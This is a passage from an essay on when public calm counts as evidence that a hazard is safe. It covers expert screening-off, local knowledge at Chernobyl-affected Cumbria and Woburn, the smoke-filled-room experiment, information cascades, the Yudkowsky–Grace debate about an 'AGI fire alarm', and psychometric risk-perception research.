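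Chad might also check Beth's general reliability and then copy her answer without checking it. Barnett accepts that this gives an onlooker some reason to trust Beth more, but he attributes that reason to Chad's favourable assessment of her, not to his agreement. If Chad had assessed Beth and then missed the exam through illness, an onlooker who knew of the assessment would have the same reason to trust her answer. This seems the best way to settle the dispute. Coady and Lackey are right that a choice of whom to trust can carry information, but that information is about the source, and someone who already has it gains nothing from the copied opinion.

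The public knows far more about some of its sources than others. People can compare a weather forecast with the sky the next day, and after a few years they have hundreds of results to judge by. Residents below a dam may never see an engineer's assurance properly tested until it proves wrong. They may trust the engineer because of a job title or a confident manner, and in that case the fact that thousands of people trust the same engineer is weak evidence of the engineer's competence.

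### When to use the experts' view instead

If the public's calm comes entirely from experts, anyone who can find out what the experts think should rely on that and ignore the calm. Statisticians call this *screening off*, because the experts' view makes the public's calm redundant as evidence. It happens when, for any given expert view, the public is equally likely to be calm whether or not the hazard is serious. The likelihood ratio for calm is then 1, as it was for Goldman's followers.

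Suppose again that 20% of dams with known cracks are unsafe. Experts reassure the public about 90% of the sound dams and 20% of the unsafe ones, and warn it about the rest. The public has no other information, and is calm in 90% of cases after reassurance and in 40% after a warning. People are therefore calm about 85% of sound dams and 50% of unsafe ones, which gives the following estimates.

| What the stranger knows | Chance that the dam is unsafe |
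|---|---|
| Only the base rate | 20% |
| The public is calm | 13% |
| Experts have reassured the public | 5% |
| Experts have reassured the public, and it is calm | 5% |
| Experts have issued a warning | 67% |
| Experts have issued a warning, and the public is calm | 67% |

In this example, public calm is useful to a stranger who can't find out what the experts think, because it is a rough sign that the experts are not worried. Once the stranger knows the experts' view, the calm adds no evidence about the risk. This matters most in the last row, where the public has only failed to react to a warning, though it can look as if people considered the warning and rejected it.

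Even a reliable public can be screened off. In another of Barnett's cases, Dawn asks three reliable friends who have worked independently, and adopts whichever answer most of them give. She may well be more reliable than any one of them, but her answer tells nothing new to someone who already knows all three of theirs. In the same way, a public that follows the balance of expert opinion could be right nearly all the time and still add nothing to a survey of the experts.

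The argument depends on the public having no information of its own, and on the stranger knowing the views that the public relied on. At Wana, the civil servant said people were relying on Iraqi experts, while the loudest warnings came from American ones. A stranger who knew only the American view could still learn something from calm that was based on the Iraqi tests. The stranger would need to find out what those tests had measured, and after that the number of residents who trusted them would hardly matter.

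### What local people know

Sometimes local people have information the experts lack. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. In June the government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep there, at first for three weeks. Scientists expected the soil to lock in the caesium, as clay does. But in the acid, peaty soils of the uplands, plants kept absorbing it and sheep kept eating the plants. The last restrictions ended in 2012.

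The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the sheep farmers and found that they knew a lot that was relevant to the scientists' work. In one trial, scientists spread bentonite, a clay mineral, on the ground to soak up the caesium, and fenced sheep into plots to compare the results. The farmers warned that sheep used to the open fell would lose condition if penned in, spoiling the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later gave up the trial for much the same reason.

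In Woburn, Massachusetts, residents found evidence of the hazard itself. Anne Anderson, whose son developed leukaemia in 1972, kept meeting other families whose children had it, and suspected the tap water. Residents had complained for years about its taste and smell. In 1979 the authorities closed two of the town's wells after tests found industrial solvents in them. Families mapped the leukaemia cases, and later worked with Harvard biostatisticians on a health survey that linked childhood leukaemia to water from the two wells. Critics questioned the survey's methods, partly because local volunteers did the interviews, but a later state study also linked the disease to exposure during pregnancy. The sociologist Phil Brown called this kind of work by residents *popular epidemiology*.

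In both places the people with local knowledge were objecting or alarmed, and they could point to things others could check, such as the condition of a sheep or the addresses of sick children. Calm can also reflect local knowledge, but only about dangers whose signs those people would notice. If the Cumbrian farmers had been calm about their flocks' general health, that would have been good evidence that the sheep were healthy, because the farmers handled them all year and would have seen weight loss or lameness. Their calm would not have been evidence about caesium, because contaminated sheep look the same as any others.

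Local knowledge may also be held by very few people. Woburn had more than 35,000 inhabitants, and only about a dozen families had a child with leukaemia. A poll in the mid-1970s might well have found the town calm about cancer, because so few of those sampled would have noticed anything. Asking the people most exposed to a hazard what they have seen is a better way to find local knowledge than counting how many residents are worried.

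Local people can help even if they are no more reliable than the experts, because they may question different assumptions. *The value of independence between experts* argues that groups that draw on a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to accept a false hypothesis. Someone who knew the Cumbrian ground might have asked why the scientists expected peat to behave like clay. But a viewpoint helps only if somebody voices it, and people who are calm about a hazard have little reason to question how others have studied it.

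### Objections that experts leave unanswered

People who rely on experts sometimes hear an objection that the experts seem to have ignored, such as that a safety test used the wrong kind of soil. The philosophers Hrishikesh Joshi and Neil Levy disagree about whether people can reasonably stay calm when this happens. Joshi (2025) builds on work by Ava Thomas Wright, who argued that laypeople can trust scientists only if they have some assurance that the scientists can answer every objection that might undermine their conclusions. Since laypeople can't tell good objections from bad ones, Wright concluded that nobody should censor even the bad ones. Joshi adds that experts must actually answer them, in public. He thinks other scientists need these answers too, because each is an expert only in a very narrow field and has to trust colleagues about everything else.

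Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, replies that if this were right, answering objections wouldn't help, because someone who can't tell a good objection from a bad one can't tell a good answer from an evasive one either. At Johnstown, for example, the club's dismissive reply to Fulton's inspection report would have satisfied a resident who only wanted to see that the objection got a reply.

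Levy's alternative adapts Goldberg's idea of coverage to objections: "if that were a good objection, it would have been appropriately addressed by now." A layperson can reason this way if they have good reason to believe that experts would address any objection worth addressing, that they would change their minds if it were strong enough, and that news of the change would get out. Levy accepts that small or obscure changes might not make the news, so he wouldn't dismiss a video claiming that doubling carbon dioxide warms the climate by 2.45 to 3.98 degrees instead of 2.5 to 4. But he thinks people would hear if experts changed their minds about the broad outlines of something central to public policy.

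This is a good answer to Joshi where a field has a long record of correcting itself. It helps less with a new or neglected hazard, because Levy derives the claims about how experts respond to objections from the assumption that the experts are reliable, which may itself be in doubt. He also concedes that someone who dismisses a good objection to bad science may be reasoning in the same way as someone who dismisses a bad objection to good science. The difference is whether the experts are reliable, which a layperson may be unable to tell.

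Goldman points out that a layperson who can't follow the evidence may still notice that one side in a debate rebuts every point while the other never does. He counts this as some evidence of greater expertise, though not conclusive, and warns that a polished speaker can give the same impression without knowing more. Experts may leave a single objection unanswered only because they think it too weak to bother with. Their silence is more worrying if they have answered other objections of similar quality, or if several specialists in the same field keep raising this one.

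## Experiments on how people read each other's calm

People watch each other, which is one reason their judgements are correlated and a large crowd gives only as much evidence as a few independent people would. Someone who isn't sure whether a smell is dangerous will often check how everyone else is reacting. If the others are checking too, a whole room can look calm although nobody in it has a good reason to be. Psychologists produced this effect in the 1960s, and one of their experiments later became the basis of an argument about AI.

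### The smoke-filled room

For *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latané and Darley invited male Columbia University students to an interview about city life and had them fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room. White smoke then came through a wall vent. The experimenters watched through a one-way mirror and ended the test after six minutes if nobody had come out to report the smoke, which by then was thick enough to make people cough.

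Of 24 students who waited alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. Of ten others who each waited with two actors who ignored the smoke, only one reported it. In eight groups of three real participants, somebody reported the smoke in three groups (38%).

If the three people in each group had acted independently, each with the same 75% chance of reporting the smoke as a student alone, all three would have failed to report it only 1.6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25). About 98% of the groups should therefore have reported the smoke. But only three of the 24 people in the groups reported it, and only one did so in the first four minutes.

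All the students who stayed said they had rejected the idea that the smoke was a fire, according to the original report, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts quotes in a 2021 essay. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and several for smog. Two students from different groups suggested it was a "truth gas" that would make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all claimed to have paid little or no attention to the other people in the room.

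A hypothetical onlooker can see the students but not the vent. The onlooker thinks there is a 10% chance of smoke and knows that students never report smoke that isn't there. The table shows what the onlooker should conclude from seeing everyone stay put.

| Who stays put | How often this happens if there is smoke | Onlooker's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 25% | 2.7% |
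| Three students, if they acted independently | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Three students, at the rate observed | 62.5% | 6.5% |
| One student beside two passive actors | 90% | 9.1% |

A group of three calm students was weaker evidence of safety than one calm student alone, because each person in the group was reacting partly to the others' calm, which gave no information about the smoke.

### How far the result extends

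With only eight groups, the 95% confidence interval for the true reporting rate is very wide, from about 9% to 76%, but all of it is well below 98%. The participants were also students in a psychology experiment, where researchers sometimes stage strange events, and some of those who stayed guessed that the smoke was part of it.

*Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* (Kinateder and Warren, 2016) describes a similar test with a fire alarm. In it, 150 people did a picture-matching task, half in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy. In the real room, 17 of 25 people left when they were alone, 3 of 25 when a companion ignored the alarm, and 23 of 25 when the companion walked out. In the virtual room, 9, 6 and 15 left in the same three conditions. Only 20% of the people in the real room thought the alarm was part of the experiment. But the companion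 was always an actor or a computer-generated figure, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when several unsure people watch each other.

In most experiments on emergencies, people helped less when others were present. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, describes a 1981 review in which people alone helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. *The Bystander-Effect*, by Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that company reduced helping by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, a modest effect. The effect was smaller when the other bystanders were real participants than when they were actors who did nothing, so the 10% rate beside two actors is a poor guide to ordinary crowds.

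The effect was also smaller in dangerous emergencies. The British Psychological Society describes an earlier experiment by Fischer in which participants saw a man turn violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those who were with someone else. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues think people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and with more certainty.

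Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020), in *Would I be helped?*, studied security-camera footage of real public conflicts in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and found that somebody intervened in nine out of ten. Typically three or four people did so, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019). The footage came from areas with many bars and nightclubs, where some bystanders may have been drinking.

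These results are compatible with the laboratory ones, because the chance that somebody helps can rise even when each bystander is less likely to help. Suppose a person alone helps 50% of the time, and each member of a crowd of ten helps only 20% of the time. If they decide independently, somebody in the crowd will help 89% of the time. The smoke experiment was unusual in that even the chance of anybody acting was lower in groups.

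People can see that a street fight is an emergency, but a technical risk is more like smoke that might be steam, because they can't tell by looking whether there is an emergency. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* (Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues, 2015) also cites a study in which experts relied less on information from other people than untrained participants did. The evidence from street fights is therefore a weak reason to trust public calm about a chemical or a dam, where the danger is hard to see and most of the public is untrained.

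### Worried people who look calm

*Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when many people are privately worried but each believes the others are as calm as they look. A frightened student who doesn't want to look foolish keeps writing while glancing at the others. The others see a student who looks calm, so they keep writing too.

The students who stayed in the smoke experiment may have been sincerely calm, since they said they had concluded that there was no fire. Latané and Darley favoured this explanation, in which passive companions change how people interpret the smoke. Kinateder and Warren's results fit hidden worry somewhat better. Their participants' ratings of the danger did not differ reliably with what the companion did, although the companion's behaviour strongly affected whether they left.

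People may also stay calm because they leave the problem to somebody else. In another experiment from 1968, described by Barleben and O'Mahony, Latané and Darley had students listen over an intercom as another student seemed to have a seizure. The students were slower to report it if they believed more people were listening. They couldn't tell how the other listeners were reacting, so they can't have been copying their calm.

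It matters to anyone using calm as evidence whether people are hiding their worry or have sincerely reassured each other. An anonymous poll could uncover hidden worry, because people would report high concern when asked even though they were carrying on as usual. But if they have sincerely reassured each other, they will report calm in the poll too, and the results won't show where that calm came from.

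Researchers can measure pluralistic ignorance by asking people both what they think and what they believe others think. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber published a survey in 2022 that asked 6,119 Americans about climate change in this way. Between 80% and 90% of them underestimated how many Americans were concerned about climate change or supported major policies against it. Actual support for the policies ranged from 66% to 80%, while the average guesses ranged from 37% to 43%. People who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess something near 50%, which may explain part of the gap but wouldn't explain why the average guesses fell below 50%.

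Anyone who judged the danger of climate change by how worried other Americans seemed would have relied on a large underestimate of public worry. The error can sustain itself, because worried people who expect others to disagree may keep quiet, which makes worry look even rarer.

### Copying in sequence

Calm can spread even among people who reason well and have nothing to hide. In an *information cascade*, one person after another copies earlier choices instead of using their own information. The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in a 1997 experiment with two urns. Urn A held two light balls and one dark one, and urn B held two dark balls and one light one. The experimenters chose an urn at random. Students then took turns drawing a ball from it, looking at it privately, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it came from. They earned money for correct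 guesses. Each student heard the earlier guesses but did not see the earlier balls.

A light ball makes urn A twice as likely as urn B. Suppose the first two students both draw light balls and say "A". Assuming students go with their own ball when the evidence is otherwise even, these two guesses put the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of A. If the third student draws a dark ball, the odds fall to 2 to 1, so A is still the better guess. The third student would therefore have said "A" whatever the colour of the ball, so the fourth student learns nothing from that guess and is in the same position as the third. The same is true of everyone after that. Anderson and Holt saw such cascades in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses favoured one urn strongly enough to start one.

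A cascade settles on the wrong urn if the first two students both draw the less common colour, which has a probability of one in nine. The probability that they both draw the more common colour is four in nine. Otherwise their guesses cancel out and the process starts again, so one cascade in five is wrong, however many people join it. If 1,000 people had instead shown each other the balls they drew, the majority colour would almost certainly have identified the urn.

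If everyone in a town takes their cue from the first few residents to react, the calm of 10,000 people may be no better evidence than the calm of two. A few facts that everyone can see may also be enough to end that calm. In the urn experiment, someone who openly drew three dark balls would make A the less likely answer, even after hundreds of people had said "A".

Real crowds probably copy less than this model implies. In 2010 the economist Georg Weizsäcker pooled data from many such experiments and looked at cases where people would have done better to follow the others than their own information. They followed the others less than half the time. Sticking with their own information cost them money, but it let later participants learn something from their guesses.

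### Warnings passed from person to person

Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier (2015) studied what happens to information about a risk as people pass it on. The first person in each chain of ten people read press articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, then told a second person about it, who told a third, and so on.

The messages became shorter and less accurate as people passed them on, and chains that started with the same information ended with quite different accounts. People conveyed their opinions of the risk better than the facts. Speakers tended to reshape the message to fit their existing views, which influenced the next person's judgement. In the researchers' computer simulations, small initial leanings grew more extreme, even if the original message contradicted them.

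Retelling can produce alarm as easily as calm. A group that is already nervous may turn a balanced report into a frightening one, while a relaxed group may play down a real warning until it disappears. Someone ten conversations away from an engineer can truthfully say they have heard about the problem with the dam without knowing what the engineer found. If they are calm, theirs is not *informed calm*, which is calm among people who have heard both the warnings and the grounds for them. The experiment covered only one chemical, and people outside a laboratory can look up the facts, so its results may overstate how much information is lost. Still, they are a reason to ask people what they have heard about a hazard as well as whether it worries them.

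### The argument about fire alarms

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, applied the smoke experiment to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people can. Many people thought work on making AGI safe could wait until AGI was clearly close. Yudkowsky replied that no such moment would come, because AGI has no equivalent of a fire alarm.

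He thinks smoke seeping under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. An alarm gets people out because it creates *common knowledge*, meaning that everybody hears it and knows the others hear it too, so nobody has to fear looking foolish for leaving.

According to Yudkowsky, nothing short of AGI will do the same for worry about AI, because people can always explain a warning sign away. The computer Deep Blue's win over the world chess champion in 1997 showed some progress in AI, but it also showed that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. The public can't count on experts to see a breakthrough coming either. Yudkowsky notes that in 1901 Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible,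 and three years later he oversaw the first one.

Yudkowsky offers a test for people who feel too uncertain to act. He asks them to imagine that everyone else shares their estimate of when AGI will arrive and agrees on what to do about it. If acting would then feel much easier, doubts about the date were not what held them back.

In a 2021 reply to Yudkowsky, Grace argues that fire alarms don't work the way he describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants sitting with passive actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. She thinks alarms get people out in other ways, by waking those who are asleep, making an unbearable noise, and giving cautious people something to point to besides their own nerves. In schools and dormitories, anyone who stays inside will also be in trouble with the authorities. Someone wrote the evacuation rule long before any fire,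 when being cautious didn't look like fear.

Other experiments support her. Kinateder and Warren's participants could hear the alarm and see that their companion had noticed it, yet only 3 of 25 left the real room when the companion stayed. *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition* describes passengers on a bus that stopped in a tunnel as artificial smoke surrounded it. They stayed seated through the smoke and then a siren, and the first of them got up only when a recorded voice told them to leave. They knew they were in an evacuation test, which may have made them wait for instructions.

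Grace also thinks that people rarely need an alarm, because concern normally builds through conversation. Somebody casually asks whether anyone else smells smoke, another person agrees, and a third goes to look. Whoever leaves first risks embarrassment, but makes it easier for the next person to leave. Kinateder and Warren's results support her here too, since 23 of 25 people left the real room when their companion did.

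Grace gives examples of societies gradually acting on ambiguous evidence, including the cases of the ozone layer and recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. A few scientists became worried about certain DNA experiments, and concern grew until researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss the dangers. Other scientists objected throughout. Grace knows of no single event that made this worry respectable.

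She accepts that people take fewer precautions when others are watching, and thinks they should try to correct for this. But she doubts that groups are always the ones who are wrong, because people on their own may overreact, and embarrassment may usefully restrain them. Embarrassment can also push people towards worry. Once a worry has become associated with a political side, members of that side may be embarrassed not to share it.

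Grace is more convincing than Yudkowsky about how fire alarms work, but his conclusion could still be right. If hardly any danger comes with an event that makes worry socially safe, AI probably won't either. Their main disagreement is over how well people manage without such an event. Grace's examples show that people sometimes manage, but she picked cases in which there had been plenty of caution. Such a list would leave out cases in which concern came too late or never came, so we can't use it to judge how often gradual argument works.

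Events since 2017 look more like Grace's account. By the autumn of 2026, polls that asked Americans about AI found wide concern, although no AGI had arrived to settle the matter. Yudkowsky also predicted that people would not agree on how close AGI was, and wide concern doesn't refute that.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about embarrassment, his point isn't evidence that AI is dangerous. If people would keep quiet whether or not the danger was real, their silence has a likelihood ratio near 1. If Grace is right, calm becomes better evidence the longer people have been free to argue about a risk. The students in the smoke experiment had only six minutes, and those in groups barely discussed what they saw. Over several years of open argument, a real danger would usually give worried people more and more evidence to cite.

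## Surveys of what the public worries about and why

The students in the smoke experiment faced one hazard, but outside the laboratory people face hundreds, and they are calm about some and afraid of others. Calm would be a good sign of safety if people were calm about the hazards that do little harm and afraid of the ones that do a lot. Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people to rate many hazards side by side to see how closely their fears match the harm.

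### Nuclear power and X-rays

In the late 1970s Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, psychologists in Oregon, asked four groups to rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. Three were lay groups: members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), college students, and members of the Active Club, a business club. The fourth was 15 experts in risk assessment. Their paper *Rating the Risks* explains that participants put the items in order, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky.

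The groups disagreed most strikingly about two technologies that involve radiation. Slovic's later review, *Perception of risk* (1987), gives the rankings, where 1 is the riskiest of the 30.

| Group | Nuclear power | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters | 1 | 22 |
| Students | 1 | 17 |
| Active Club | 8 | 24 |
| Experts | 20 | 7 |

The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year, while the lay ratings followed it only moderately. The League members and students rated nuclear power the riskiest even though they thought it killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, so mistaken death counts don't explain their view of it.

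Respondents' answers about a disastrous year explain more. Almost 40% expected nuclear power to kill over 10,000 people in such a year, and more than 25% expected at least 100,000 deaths. The Reactor Safety Study, the main official assessment at the time, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any given year.

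The researchers also asked people to rate each hazard on nine scales, such as how new it was, how far people could control it, and whether it killed people one at a time or many at once. This approach became known as the *psychometric* study of risk. A *factor analysis*, which finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together, reduced the nine scales to two factors. *Dread* covers hazards that people find frightening, uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. *Unfamiliarity*, which the researchers called unknown risk, covers hazards that are new, delayed in their effects, and poorly understood by science or by the people exposed. Laypeople's ratings of risk were much more closely related to dread than to unfamiliarity. The experts' ratings were not related to any of the nine scales.

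Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the exercise with 75 American adults recruited online in 2013. The new ranking of the 30 risks had a correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean the same order) with the 1978 ranking. Nuclear power scored 64, second only to handguns at 77, and X-rays scored 20.

Participants thought that X-rays did their harm more slowly than nuclear power (5.7 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale) and that exposed people knew about equally little about either risk (3.9 against 3.6). They dreaded X-rays much less (2.5 against 5.3) and thought them much less capable of killing many people at once (2.0 against 6.0). Slow, poorly understood harm was not enough by itself to make participants rate X-rays as very risky.

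### How well the two factors hold up

Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, surveyed 382 people about 24 activities, including newer concerns such as global warming and fake news. They again found the two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, in the averaged ratings, but only modest support for them in the ratings of individuals. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* criticizes the model for leaving most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. Researchers have replicated the results many times, but nearly always with the same method, so the replications would repeat any fault in it.

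The factors also vary with the hazard. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) analysed Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. For all four, dread, catastrophe and death formed one factor, and being unknown to scientists and unknown to the public formed another. For two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third.

Averages are enough for some purposes when a stranger is trying to interpret a town's calm, because the stranger needs to know how a whole public tends to react to a type of hazard. A more serious limitation is that these surveys measure only prompted concern. They can show that people are relaxed about X-rays, but they can't reveal *uninformed calm*, which is calm among people who haven't heard the warnings. Someone who has worked beside an obscure solvent for years without thinking about it may call it new and worrying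 after reading its name in a questionnaire.

### Judging deaths from the news or from acquaintances

People's estimates of how often a hazard kills are easier to check than their ratings of its risk, because governments count deaths. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters which cause of death in each of 106 pairs killed more Americans. The pairs came from a list of 41 causes.

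Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes as the more common cause of death. Asthma killed about 20 times as many people as tornadoes, yet 58% of the students chose tornadoes. And 74% of them thought smallpox killed more people than the smallpox vaccine, although nobody in the United States had died of smallpox since 1949. They did better on most pairs in which one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other.

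The researchers suspected that people were judging by how easily examples came to mind (the *availability heuristic*), and that the examples came from newspapers. A local newspaper mentioned homicide 9.6 times as often as suicide, though homicide killed 23% fewer people. It never mentioned 19 causes of death, including diabetes, breast cancer and tuberculosis. Psychologists and popular writers later cited the study as proof that people overestimate dramatic deaths because the news is full of them.

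If that were right, public calm would mostly show what journalists had left out. But the original researchers never tested statistically whether people misjudged dramatic causes of death differently from quiet ones. Pachur (2024) ran that test in *The perception of dramatic risks*, using their data and two later datasets from Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries the media gave dramatic deaths more coverage than their numbers warranted, but only in the original American data did people overestimate dramatic deaths and underestimate quiet ones. Across the three datasets, the data were about seven times as likely under a statistical model without this bias as under one with it, a ratio called a *Bayes factor*.

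People's estimates instead followed how many cases they could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances. The evidence favored this link by about 120 to 1. This habit is sensible because, in the German, Swiss and American data, the cases people knew of tracked real death rates more closely than media coverage did.

Judging a risk by what happens to acquaintances works well for common diseases but badly for many technical risks. Suppose a chemical kills one person in 10,000 every year, and a typical person would hear about a death among 150 acquaintances. That person has about a 1.5% chance of hearing of a victim in a given year and about 14% over ten years, even though the chemical would kill 30,000 people a year in a country of 300 million. Even people who knew a victim might remember the death as cancer and never connect it with the chemical. If the victims all worked in a few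 factories, most of the public would know none of them.

Pachur tested people's estimates of how often known causes of death occur, not how much people worry about them. He notes that the media may still influence concern, but that the evidence is mixed. In one study, Americans and Hungarians differed in their perceptions of risk much as their countries' media differed in coverage. In another, which followed people's perceptions over time, changes in the coverage of a risk made no difference to how people perceived it. The comparison between countries is weaker evidence, because Hungary and the United States also differed in many other ways that could affect worry.

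### How a warning grows or fades

News coverage is only one of the channels through which the public learns about a hazard. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) borrows an idea from communications engineering, that each transmitter on a line can strengthen or weaken a signal. Here the transmitters include scientists, regulators, journalists, campaigners and circles of friends. Each selects part of the information it receives, interprets it, attaches values to it and passes on the new version. *Social amplification* occurs when this process makes the public response stronger than the experts' assessment would suggest, and *social attenuation* when it makes the response weaker.

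Their main example of amplification is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They judged that the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the company that ran the plant, tightened regulation and increased opposition to nuclear power. Their examples of attenuation are radon gas in homes, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, which are carcinogens that can occur in peanut butter. Experts had documented a significant danger in each case, but the public showed relatively little interest.

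The case of ethylene dibromide shows that the filtering can start with the experts. The chemical was used to fumigate soil and grain, and leaded petrol also gave it off. In 1984, amid intense public concern about contaminated food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that petrol emissions were also a significant source. Journalists, politicians and the public therefore heard from the start about cancer risks from food and water, but not from the air. Calm about the air would have been poor evidence that it was safe, even among people alarmed about the chemical in food and water.

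Kasperson and colleagues called their account a framework, not yet a full theory. It can describe almost any public reaction after the event, but gives little basis for predicting which hazards people will ignore. They also deny that there is a "true" risk that society then distorts, because they count the social consequences as part of the risk. That makes sense for a company estimating what an accident might cost it, but someone who wants to know how many people a chemical will kill still needs to separate the deaths from the reaction to them.

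In a 1991 essay, Roger and Jeanne Kasperson described *hidden hazards*, which go unnoticed or unattended until they become disasters. Some stay hidden because the harm builds up slowly, over a wide area, and appears long after its cause. Others affect people at the margins of a society or economy, whom the majority rarely sees. Others involve values or benefits that make people reluctant to look for harm. Asbestos, a profitable and widely used material that made workers ill decades after they breathed it in, fits all three descriptions.

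### Where calm is the weakest evidence

If these accounts are right, public calm should tell us least about harms that are slow, invisible or familiar, that mainly affect workers, or that come with a benefit people want to keep. People notice few cases of slow or invisible harms. Familiar harms no longer attract attention, as at Johnstown, where people had heard the same warning many times. Workplace harms affect a small part of the population, and the employer may hold the medical records.

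The evidence on whether perceived benefits are related to perceived risks depends on how researchers collect it. Fox-Glassman and Weber had some participants rate risks and others rate benefits, and found no relationship between the two across the 30 items. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey had everybody rate both, and found a very strong inverse relationship: people who saw a larger benefit tended to see a smaller risk. The second design is better for studying this relationship because it compares the same person's two judgements, but it can't show whether people play down the risks of what they like or like things more because they think them safe.

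An invented example shows why the type of hazard matters. Suppose that 10% of dreaded hazards and 10% of quiet hazards are serious. Suppose also that the public stays calm about 20% of serious dreaded hazards and 50% of minor ones, but about 85% of serious quiet hazards and 95% of minor ones.

| Type of hazard | Likelihood ratio of calm | Estimate after calm | Estimate after alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
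| Dreaded | 0.40 | 4.3% | 15% |
| Quiet | 0.89 | 9.0% | 25% |

With these numbers, calm about a dreaded hazard more than halves the estimate, while calm about a quiet hazard hardly changes it. People are quick to worry about dreaded hazards, so if they are calm, something has probably reassured them. Alarm is stronger evidence when the hazard is quiet. People who fear a familiar workplace dust that does its harm slowly have probably seen or heard something specific, whereas fear of a nuclear plant is common even when the plant is safe.

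The prediction has exceptions. The students in the original survey ranked pesticides fourth of the 30 hazards, while the experts ranked them eighth. The alarm over ethylene dibromide in food also concerned a slow and invisible harm. Once someone has publicised such a harm, its invisibility may add to people's fear. Calm about a slow poison is therefore weakest as evidence before anyone has publicised the poison. People who stay calm after wide publicity may have a better reason for it.

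Kasperson and colleagues picked radon, smoking, seat belts and aflatoxins as cases where experts saw a serious danger and the public was relaxed, so these cases don't test the prediction. A proper test would start with slow or familiar hazards chosen without regard to how they turned out, and compare the public's reaction to the serious ones with its reaction to the minor ones.

### The finite pool of worry

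People might also be calm about one hazard because they are worried about another. According to the *finite pool of worry* hypothesis, which the psychologist Elke Weber helped develop, people have a limited emotional capacity for worry, so growing more worried about one threat makes them less worried about others. If this is right, a recession could make the public calmer about a dam even if the dam were no safer.

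The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually good chance to test the idea because it gave much of the world a large new worry within weeks. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), which Weber co-wrote, tracked people's reported attention and worries in three countries, along with news coverage and Twitter posts. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. The researchers concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found only limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

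Other results from the pandemic mostly fit that distinction. Between 2019 and 2021, people posted fewer tweets about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher. Those tweets also expressed less fear and anger, which fits the original hypothesis better. But the people who tweet about climate change can differ from one week to the next, so a change in tone doesn't show that anyone became less worried. A panel survey avoided this problem by questioning the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Their concern about climate change declined little, and they considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19 even in the first summer of the pandemic.

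A new crisis can draw attention away from a hazard and so lower its salience, even while just as many people remain worried about it. This may be true of AI in American polls. A war or an epidemic would lower the salience of serious and minor hazards alike, so such a fall is almost no evidence of safety. A fall in the concern people report when asked directly about the hazard would be more informative, particularly if the same people had answered both times.

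### What laypeople count that death tolls omit

Slovic argued that laypeople ranked nuclear power and X-rays differently from experts partly because they have a richer idea of risk. They sometimes lack information, he said, but they also have legitimate concerns that death counts leave out. People care whether those who bear a risk chose it, whether they can control it, whether they share in the benefits, and whether it could kill a great many people at once.

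Suppose a sport kills 100 people a year, all of whom chose to take part, and a chemical plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would kill 10,000 neighbours who gain nothing from the plant. The expected number of deaths is 100 a year in both cases. Someone can know this and still want the government to deal with the plant first. They may think it unfair to impose a danger on people who get nothing in return, or believe that losing a whole town is worse than losing the same number of people one by one.

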